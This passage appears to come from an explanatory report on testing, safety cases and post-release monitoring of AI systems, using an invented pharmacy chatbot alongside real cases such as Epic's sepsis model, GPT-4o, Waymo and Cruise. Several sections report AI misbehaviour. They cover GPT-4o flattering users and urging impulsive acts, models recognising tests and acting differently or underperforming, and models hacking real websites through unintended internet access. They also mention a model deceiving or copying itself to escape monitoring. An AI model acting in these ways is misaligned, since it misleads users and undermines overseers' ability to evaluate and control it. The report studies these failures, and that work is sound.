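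Hospitals still can't rely on one another's results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, at 37. Using Emory's setting at Michigan would miss many cases, and using Michigan's at Emory would give staff too many alerts. Even with each site's own setting, between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered an alert did not have sepsis. The researchers had to exclude 30% of Michigan's cases because they met the definition of sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when the model makes no reliable prediction. They also did not study whether the model saves lives.

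Wong and colleagues add that health systems commonly adopt such tools without checking them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

### A harm nobody measured

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version agreed with users too much, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday the 25th. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version.

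OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI had run its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. These users seemed to like the new version. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. Managers gave more weight to the measurements than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

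None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying related questions such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but ChatGPT could encourage a bad decision even when the user had no malicious intent.

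A user trial ten times the size would have measured approval more precisely but still missed the harm, because people often enjoy agreement. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the company trained the model partly to win approval and then took approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A dose check built from the leaflets the model learned from has the same weakness. This explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and outsiders lack the training records to confirm it, but the absence of a sycophancy test is not in doubt.

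This was probably not limited to one release. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as confirming a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

OpenAI promised to add checks for sycophancy to its release tests, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to what expert testers notice. The first change addresses only sycophancy. The other two could catch a harm that nobody has thought to measure, if managers are willing to delay a release on a hunch.

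The invented pharmacy could make the same mistake with a much simpler product. If its release tests count only dangerous doses, a version that refers every customer to the pharmacist will get a perfect score, even though it will leave a hundred people waiting by lunchtime. The pharmacy's hazard analysis already includes customers left without an answer, so the pharmacy can at least make sure that every listed hazard has a test.

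### A different format, or different software

Many safety benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark easily, and developers usually test the model alone. Customers type whatever they like, and their requests often reach the model through other software. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much these two differences matter.

The main experiment tested six leading models, as they stood in February 2026, on four sets of questions covering social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy, and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. Each model answered the questions directly and through three kinds of surrounding software. The first let the model reason in steps and use simple tools. The second had another copy of the model criticise the draft answer. The third split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate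 copy and combined the replies. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 answers.

| How the model received the question | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% |
| With reasoning steps and tools | 75.1% |
| With a critic | 75.0% |
| Split into parts | 68.6% |

Splitting produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Much of the damage seems to have occurred because the copies that worked on the parts almost never received the multiple-choice options, although the copy that combined their replies did. When Gringras put the options back, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Meta's Llama 4 recovered nothing.

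A customer's question can lose information in the same way. Suppose a mother tells the invented pharmacy's chatbot that her daughter is four, describes the fever and asks how much syrup to give. If the pharmacy has added software that splits long messages, the copy of the model that drafts the dose may not receive the child's age. The developer tested the model on whole messages, so those tests would not reveal the problem.

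The averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, splitting lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic made the models more cautious about bias, which helped slightly when a passage did not contain the answer. When the passage did contain it, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. A deployer that adds a critic as a safeguard and tests only the cases where caution is correct could therefore make its system less useful without noticing.

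A smaller experiment compared formats. Five models answered 220 questions, once with options to choose from and once in their own words.

| Subject of the questions | Good answers, multiple choice | Good answers, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

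Neither multiple choice nor free text is always harder, so a developer can't apply a standard correction for format. The format can even change which model looks best. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 resisted users' opinions more often than Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but less often in free text (60% to 75%).

Some of this difference may come from the marking rather than the format, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while another language model judged the free-text ones. The surrounding software was also simpler than most commercial products, and newer models may react differently. Gringras used Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to help build the testing software, and asks for someone else to repeat the work with another model. The exact percentages will probably change, but the advice to test each model inside the software that customers will use is easier to accept,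 because the effects differed so much between models.

Gringras also calculated how reliably an overall safety score would compare models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a plausible range of 0 to 0.88. Such a score could therefore be useless or very good, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on it.

A model that passes a test may still fail if the questions are slightly reworded. Kaur distinguishes a model that refuses particular phrasings from one that avoids the harm however somebody asks. A developer who trains a model on the published test questions may teach it only to refuse those phrasings, yet believe it avoids the harm in general. Kaur recommends that developers report the usual score along with results for reworded questions and for kinds of attack that are new to the model.

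### When a model recognises the test

A test could use the right patients, measure the right harm and run inside the right software, and still mislead if the model behaves differently because it detects the test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, and that in experiments some have performed worse when tested than in other settings. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

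Developers report the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In October, Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic and two outside organisations had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for staged scenarios about blackmail and other crimes because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising them. Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour in these scenarios to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

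This problem persists in newer models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the models recognised tests, and reasoned about how they would be graded, at significant rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence against the findings on test recognition.

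Recognition weakens the inference from a clean result in a way that simple arithmetic can show. Let *a* be the share of test questions that the model recognises, and *h* its harm rate when it doesn't suspect a test. In the worst case it never does harm when it recognises one, and the tester then observes a rate of

(1 − *a*)*h*

If the model recognises nine in ten questions as tests and behaves well on those, the tester measures a tenth of the true failure rate. The 300,000 clean answers at the start of this section then count as only 30,000, which support an upper limit of one in 10,000 instead of one in 100,000. If the model recognises every question, the answers support no limit.

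The tester does not know *a*. Counting how often a model mentions a test gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic suspected Haiku 4.5 had done. Adding more questions that are equally easy to recognise does not help. Kaur makes the point in terms of information: if a model behaves one way whenever it concludes that it faces a test, all the tests together can reveal only that behaviour.

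This is a worst case, and nothing in the system cards shows that it is typical of models. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, particularly on a plain question about a dose, where it has no evident reason to act differently. Questions in customers' own words probably also contain fewer signs of a test than an elaborate story about blackmail. A harmful answer is still evidence that the model can produce it, whether or not the model suspected a test. It is less clear how often the model would do so in real use, since it may have taken the scenario for fiction. Test recognition therefore weakens claims of safety more than findings of danger.

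### Results that expire

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year in ChatGPT, and each combined many small adjustments that engineers had tested separately. Each change in the April 2025 update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they made the model sycophantic. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Retesting therefore has to cover the combined version, even when the individual changes are minor.

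A deployer may not know that its model's version has changed. Gringras had to discard 2,000 answers because they came from Google's older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. A researcher who keeps detailed records can catch this. A pharmacy that reaches its model over the internet should record which version answers each question and ask the developer for notice before the version changes.

Test results can also go out of date while the model stays the same, because the people around it adapt. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis alerts may change when doctors order antibiotics and cultures. Their definition of sepsis relied on those orders, so a model that prompts doctors to place them could appear more accurate than it is. They found no change in the overall rate of sepsis, which makes a large effect less likely. In the invented pharmacy, customers might discover that they get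 faster answers by entering an adult's age for a child. The developer's test questions all gave the true age, so they would no longer represent what those customers enter.

### What independent testers add

A developer loses money when its product fails a test, which gives it a reason to choose tests that the product will pass. It may do this without dishonesty, by ending its testing once the results look good. Kaur sees independent evaluation as the remedy for a conflict of interest that better methods can't remove. On this view, outsiders help most by judging whether the test was large enough and close enough to real use to support the developer's claim.

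An independent tester who only repeats the developer's test checks the arithmetic and little else. In the sepsis case, if the Michigan team had repeated Epic's test with Epic's definition, it might well have confirmed Epic's figures, since Singh found no error in them. The team learned something new because it tested whether the model could find sepsis before doctors did, which is what a hospital needs to know.

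Testers need access to relevant data to choose what to test. The Michigan researchers could test Epic's proprietary model without seeing inside it because their hospital held both the patients' records and the model's scores. Outside testers of chatbots rarely have such data. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of their training data and many internal test results private, that outsiders have little access to real conversations, and that leading companies run internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Without real conversations, an outsider cannot check whether the test questions resemble them.

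Outside testing is also slow. Three years passed between the release of Epic's first model and the Michigan study, and more than three between the release of the second version and the test in four health systems. The faulty GPT-4o update lasted about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. A developer could shorten the delay by letting outsiders examine a model before release, as Anthropic did with the two organisations that examined Sonnet 4.5. Their findings appeared in Anthropic's own system card, though, and readers of such a document have to trust that the developer hasn't softened or omitted anything.

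Payment creates another problem, even where the law requires a developer to hire an auditor. A tester who depends on the developer for access or the next contract has a reason to be lenient. A tester the developer does not pay needs money from elsewhere, such as a university, a government or the customers, and these will not fund a study of every product. The pharmacy could reduce the problem by letting the tester write its own questions and publish the results without anyone's approval, and by agreeing the fee before either side knows the outcome.

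Independent studies also have gaps. Wong and colleagues counted only patients who eventually had cultures and antibiotics, so their four-system study can't show how the model performs on patients whose sepsis no doctor treated, who might benefit most from an early warning.

The table sorts the evidence a developer might present, on the assumption that it carried out each test competently and reported it honestly.

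| The developer's test | Can establish | Can only suggest | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many typical questions, no dangerous answer | An upper limit on the harm rate for this version and similar questions, if the model treats them as real | The harm rate next year, or at a similar deployer | The harm rate for people or uses that the questions left out |
| A trial with a small group of users | Whether those users preferred the new version | Whether it serves them well | Harms that nobody measured, or that users enjoy |
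| A multiple-choice benchmark | The score in that format, with that way of marking | How models compare when they answer in free text | Behaviour inside a deployer's own software |
| A staged scenario in which the model does no harm | That it did none in this scenario | That it would seldom do harm in a similar real situation | How it behaves when it does not suspect a test |
| A staged scenario in which the model does harm | That it can do this harm | That it would do so in real use | How often it would do so |
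| Separate tests of each change in an update | The effect of each change on its own | That the combined version is no worse | That the changes do no harm together |

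## Deciding on release and watching the system in use

The invented pharmacy has a list of hazards, a limit, a check and some test results with known gaps. Somebody must now decide whether these justify letting customers use the chatbot. In rail, nuclear power and military aviation, engineers often set out the reasons for such a decision in a safety case.

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is what the developer wants others to accept about a named version of the system in a stated use. The evidence consists of test results, analyses and records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, which test reports alone don't provide. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, makes a safety case before it releases new driving software. The case covers the system, the methods and measures used to check it, and the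 results.

A reviewer then looks for "defeaters", Bloomfield and Rushby's term for doubts that could defeat the case. A doubt can concern the claim, the evidence or the argument. A mother's screenshot of a dangerous answer would cast doubt on the claim. The evidence may be wrong if a pharmacist marked the test answers in a hurry. The argument fails if the evidence is right but doesn't support the claim, as when every test question came from adults and the claim covers children.

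### A short safety case for the chatbot

The pharmacy's main claim is that when version 1 of the chatbot answers this pharmacy's customers, at most one answer in 100,000 gives a dangerous dose. The argument follows the fault tree, so the pharmacy needs evidence about the model, the check, and the conditions under which it can multiply their error rates.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
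|---|---|---|
| The model drafts a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers | Pharmacists found 30 in 30,000 drafts | The true rate could be a third higher by chance |
| The check misses one dangerous draft in 100 | It missed one in 100 planted errors | The model's own errors may be harder to catch |
| Every dose passes through the check | The control diagram; tests of lapsed holds | A new feature may send text straight to the screen |
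| The test questions resemble real ones | The pharmacy took them from records of phone calls | Parents may type an adult's age to get a faster answer |
| Customers use the version that the pharmacy tested | A log of versions; a check on who supplied each update | The developer may change the model without notice |

The weakest step is the one where a plausible doubt would weaken the claim most. If the model's error rate is a third higher than measured, the pharmacy can expect 1.3 dangerous answers a month instead of one. But the check may share some of the model's mistakes, which could raise the number to ten a month, so the second step is the weakest. Until the pharmacy has tested the check on real dangerous drafts, it should claim only that no more than one answer in 10,000 will be dangerous.

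Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a useful label for this situation, "not yet demonstrated". For each safeguard a system needs, the organisation records one of four findings: the evidence is sufficient, the evidence is partial, the safeguard is missing, or the safeguard exists but is not yet demonstrated. The decision-maker can withhold permission when evidence is missing, or permit a narrower use. Cuneo and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank and acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

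The table covers only one hazard. A complete case would need similar claims about customers waiting too long for a pharmacist and about the privacy of their health details.

### The Nimrod inquiry and the search for doubts

On 2 September 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire most probably started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident.

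Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He found that the people who prepared the safety case treated it as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was safe after the type had flown for over 30 years. BAE Systems handed over the safety case with about 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

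The standard criticism of safety cases is that anyone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect support for that conclusion and stop when there is enough of it. Nancy Leveson, the co-inventor of STPA, has made the same objection and would have analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. Supporters of safety cases usually reply that the case itself should record doubts and that outsiders should look for more. A reviewer then asks which doubts remain open, so adding favourable tests doesn't help unless one of them addresses the main doubt.

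Hiring an outsider isn't enough. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser on the Nimrod case, had endorsed the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. The pharmacy could give an outside pharmacist the table above and pay her to spend a day trying to find a flaw in the second step.

### Developers' risk reports in 2026

Some developers of the most capable models now publish documents that resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) presents part of its argument about sabotage by the company's own models as numbered claims with supporting evidence. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the system card, such as the one for GPT-6 Astra, which assesses a particular model at launch. A periodic report can also cover models that a company uses only internally.

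An outside review of the February report illustrates Haddon-Cave's complaint. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the part about models automating research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate, and wrote that on that evidence alone it would probably have disagreed.

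One of the main pieces of evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR found a gap in the argument too, because AI could speed up research substantially, and add to the danger, long before it automated research completely. METR was instead persuaded by evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

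Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers would reject) to "low". It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic would probably have left this out if it had only wanted to reassure readers.

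The August argument depends heavily on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many later claims would fail if this one were false. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is probably true for now but finds other steps weak, including the claim that Anthropic would probably notice and stop serious misbehaviour. He cites 141,006 test runs in which Anthropic's models had internet access that nobody intended, and in three cases hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic lists eight ways a model could cause catastrophe and then treats its answer to those eight as covering every possible way.

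| | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, August | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra card |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The company's models at that date | The company's models up to 15 July, including two for internal use | One model at launch |
| Form of argument | Partly numbered claims | Numbered claims, some depending on others | Test results and their limits |
| Main weakness | A small survey bore too much weight | Monitoring had missed real intrusions | The model may recognise tests |

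Anthropic's ratings, like the limits in the safety frameworks, have no numbers, so a reader can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has rules for choosing outside reviewers and for what they may see. Mowshowitz notes that the trust that helps govern the company can request an outside review of a risk report but had not done so for the August report. Critics can find weak reasoning in a published report without special access, but they can't check a survey's results by counting them again. METR could do this because Anthropic had shared unpublished material with it.

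### Releasing in stages

A safety case will leave some doubts that a developer can resolve only by watching real customers use the system. The developer can limit the damage from a mistake by first releasing the system to a few users, or to users who have expert help. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected customers but not to the general public.

The invented pharmacy could release its chatbot in three stages. The last two columns give the number of dangerous answers to expect if the safety case is right and the number to expect if the check doesn't work at all.

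| Stage | Questions | If the case is right | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist reads every answer before the customer does | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| One customer in five uses the chatbot for a month | 20,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| All customers use it for a month | 100,000 | 1 | 100 |

In the first stage, the pharmacist stops the dangerous answers, provided she reads carefully, and finding ten in 10,000 would immediately reveal a serious fault. Without stages, the pharmacy would discover the same fault only after up to 100 customers had received dangerous advice. The pharmacy can learn little about subtler faults from a small stage. Even if none of the 10,000 answers is dangerous, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one in 3,300, which is thirty times the claimed rate. The pharmacy should therefore treat the early stages as protection against gross errors and keep watching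 after the full release.

It should also write down in advance what will make it withdraw the chatbot. Sensible conditions would be these:

- Four dangerous answers in a month stop the whole service.
- One dangerous answer about a small child stops answers about children until somebody has found the cause.
- An unannounced change of model puts a pharmacist back in front of every answer.
- A referral queue longer than two hours stops the chatbot from taking new questions.

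Managers who choose the conditions after an incident will be under pressure to decide that it doesn't count. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to do this with their own thresholds, and argues that they should honour a threshold even when crossing it looks harmless, because that is the purpose of a commitment. Mowshowitz would let companies relax a rule on good evidence, but wants a much higher bar when the change concerns an event already on its way.

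Withdrawal also has to be possible. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. The pharmacy's old phone line handled 10,000 calls a month, a tenth of the chatbot's traffic. If the managers have since dismissed the staff, stopping the chatbot will leave almost every customer without an answer. A developer that has published its model for download can't withdraw it, because it doesn't control the copies.

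### Records from the first day

Most of what the pharmacy will need to know after an accident is impossible to reconstruct later. From the first question, it should keep:

- the customer's words, the patient's details, the draft, the check's decision and the text that appeared on the screen
- the versions of the model, the check and the dose table
- the times at which a referral began, reached a pharmacist and ended
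- every complaint, correction and report of harm
- the number of questions each month, in total and for each group with its own limit

Cuneo and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's account of what it did from the authoritative record of what happened. The pharmacy should likewise store what the customer saw, because the model's draft may have changed before it reached the screen. These records contain health information, so keeping them adds to a hazard the pharmacy has already listed. The pharmacy needs to restrict who can read them and delete them after a fixed period.

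People most often forget to measure how much customers use the system. Five dangerous answers in a month would be alarming if customers asked 100,000 questions, but within the limit if they asked a million. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, make this point about crash reports for self-driving cars. A car that covers more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash, so its crash count depends on how much and where it drives as well as how well. They add that data collected to spot incidents can be accurate but still unfit for ranking companies.

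### An alarm for the chatbot

At its limit, the invented chatbot gives one dangerous answer a month on average. Some months will have none and some will have two or three, even if nothing has changed. The pharmacy needs an alarm that goes off when the chatbot gets worse, but not because of this variation.

If dangerous answers occur independently and the pharmacy expects *λ* reports of them in a month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of at least four:

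P(4 or more) = 1 − e^(−*λ*) (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2 + *λ*³/6)

The four terms in the brackets correspond to months with no reports, one, two and three.

| What is happening | Expected reports a month | Share of months with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer a month, all reported | 1 | 2% |
| Five a month, all reported | 5 | 73% |
| Five a month, a quarter reported | 1.25 | 4% |
| Same harm rate as at first, twice as many questions, all reported | 2 | 14% |

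With full reporting, this alarm works well. It goes off falsely about once every four and a half years, and if the true number rises to five a month, it has a 93% chance of going off within two months.

But customers won't report every case. Many won't know that the dose was wrong, and a child who is sick for a day may never see a doctor. If the pharmacy hears about only a quarter of cases, the alarm sounds in about 4% of months, and the average wait is 26 months. By then, the chatbot will have given about 130 dangerous answers. Meanwhile, the managers will see a little over one report a month, close to what they expected from a chatbot at its limit.

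If the pharmacy knows that only a quarter of cases are reported, it can set the alarm at two reports. The alarm then sounds in 36% of months when there are five dangerous answers, and in about 3% when there is one. But if customers report every case, the same alarm will sound in 26% of months with nothing wrong, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. The pharmacy therefore has to estimate the share of cases that are reported. For one month, pharmacists could reread every released answer about the few most dangerous medicines and count how many of the errors they find had also been reported.

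The last row of the table shows why the alarm threshold has to depend on the number of questions. If traffic doubles and the harm rate stays the same, the pharmacy should expect two dangerous answers a month and has to raise the threshold accordingly. Failing to adjust for a drop in traffic is more dangerous. If traffic falls to 20,000 questions and the harm rate rises fivefold, the pharmacy will still get one report a month and won't notice the increase.

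The pharmacy can also detect problems without relying on customers, by counting the dangerous drafts the check holds. The check normally holds about 99 a month, which a pharmacist can confirm. If the model starts making twice as many errors, that number will rise to about 198, far outside the usual variation of about ten either way. This works only when the model gets worse. If the check gets worse and lets five dangerous drafts through, the number held falls from 99 to 95, which nobody would notice. The pharmacy can detect this by running the check every week on a stored collection of the model's real errors.

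### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo publishes the most detailed service record of any driverless car company. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
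| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. That gap is too large to be luck, and even a cautious statistical estimate puts the reduction at about 85%. The count of three could rise a little, because Waymo needs police reports to confirm how serious an injury was and lists cases as "unknown" when it can't get one in time. The benefit also varied by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes.

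The percentages depend on how the human benchmark is constructed. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues matched vehicle type, road type and location in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. Waymo's current figures leave out motorways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. They also adjust for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark for any injury would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

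Waymo's calculated reduction in injury rates depends heavily on the human benchmark. Its injury rates in San Francisco and Phoenix are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix.

An independent study reached the same general conclusion with different numbers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer with injuries. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, whereas Waymo found the larger reduction in San Francisco. The two analyses cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards busy districts may account for some of the gap. In *Rise of the machines*, the study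 behind the IIHS figures, researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, because companies had to report events as slight as a car scraping its underside when entering a car park.

Both comparisons use the average human driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. That is the right benchmark for asking whether the roads are safer with Waymo's cars than without them. Somebody deciding between a Waymo and a taxi needs the crash rate of professional drivers, but Waymo says there are no public data on it. The company can't calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers either, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. It cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average vehicle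 and 90% fewer than recent models, which suggests that little of the advantage comes from its cars being newer.

Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. It has almost reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed, but that figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding driver hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and the company's comparisons count crashes regardless of who is to blame. With one death, the required distance is about 436 million miles. This calculation uses the national death rate on all roads, so a local benchmark for city streets would give a different figure.

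Service data also cover only past driving. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version has too few on its own, so a good overall record can't show that the latest update is safe. It also provides little evidence about driving in snow, which is rare in the cities where Waymo now operates. Waymo relies on its safety case for new software and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

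Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, because American companies must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS counted 50 crashes serious enough for a police report involving cars from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and 10 involving cars from Zoox. Without the mileage, it could not calculate whether either company's cars crashed more often than human drivers.

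### Cruise in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was designed to clear the road after a minor crash of that kind, so it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

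Pulling over is a sensible response to most crashes, since a stopped car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The designers had not prepared the car for a person trapped beneath it. In STPA terms, the command to move was unsafe in that context, and the car lacked the feedback to detect this. A test of how well the car avoids pedestrians would not have revealed the problem, because the danger came from what the car did after the impact. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond to a crash.

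Cruise then failed to give regulators a full account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before staff met officials on 3 October. Staff didn't mention the dragging at those meetings. They played a video and expected officials to see it for themselves, but a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The federal road safety agency later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise paid a further $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

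A rule requiring companies to report crashes would not have been enough here, because Cruise did report this one but left out the part that made it important. The pharmacy can guard against such omissions by sending the regulator the record of what the customer saw along with its own account, and by having someone outside the chatbot team check that the account is complete.

### Incident-reporting duties and deadlines

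Several new laws make AI developers report serious incidents. They cover different companies and set different deadlines.

| Law | Who reports, and what | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers: death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
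| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers: serious incidents that involve the model | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code specifies 2 to 15 days, according to the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: "critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models: similar incidents | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |

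The EU's deadlines are the latest a provider may report, but it must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Most of the rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, are not yet in force. The EU agreed in 2026 to postpone them from August of that year to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reporting duty for the most capable general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Under the voluntary code, a company has 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of the company's control.

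California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's "critical safety incidents" include injuries or deaths from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. They also include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

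In the example of the invented pharmacy, neither American law would require anyone to report the four-year-old's poisoning. The pharmacy isn't a frontier developer, and a wrong dose for one child is not a critical safety incident even for the company that built the model. In the EU, the duty to report would depend on whether the chatbot counts as high-risk, which depends largely on whether it is a medical device. If it is, the older rules for device makers already require reports of serious harm.

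The OECD article on AI incidents argues that a single reporting form can't serve both accidents and attacks. After an attack, other companies need to know how easily someone could repeat it, how widely the method is known and which products share the weak component. Requiring those details for every accident would obscure the facts that matter in an accident, such as who was hurt and what the system did. The form therefore needs extra fields that companies fill in only for attacks.

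## Dividing the duties between developer, deployer, tester and user

Most of the work described so far could fall to more than one organisation. For example, the invented pharmacy and its developer could both watch for dangerous answers, so each might assume the other was doing it. A sensible rule is to give a duty to whoever knows about the hazard and can act on it.

Often no single party both knows about a danger and can prevent it. The developer may learn that its model confuses two medicines with similar names, but only the pharmacy can have its staff answer the phones again that afternoon. The developer then has a duty to tell the pharmacy, and the pharmacy has a duty to act. A company could escape its duties under the rule by deliberately staying ignorant, so the rule should treat a party as knowing whatever it could easily discover.

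Customers should have few duties under this rule. A mother can enter her child's age correctly, but she asked about the dose because she didn't know it, so she can't tell whether the answer is right. If a company's terms of use make her responsible for checking every answer, the company is giving that job to the person least able to do it.

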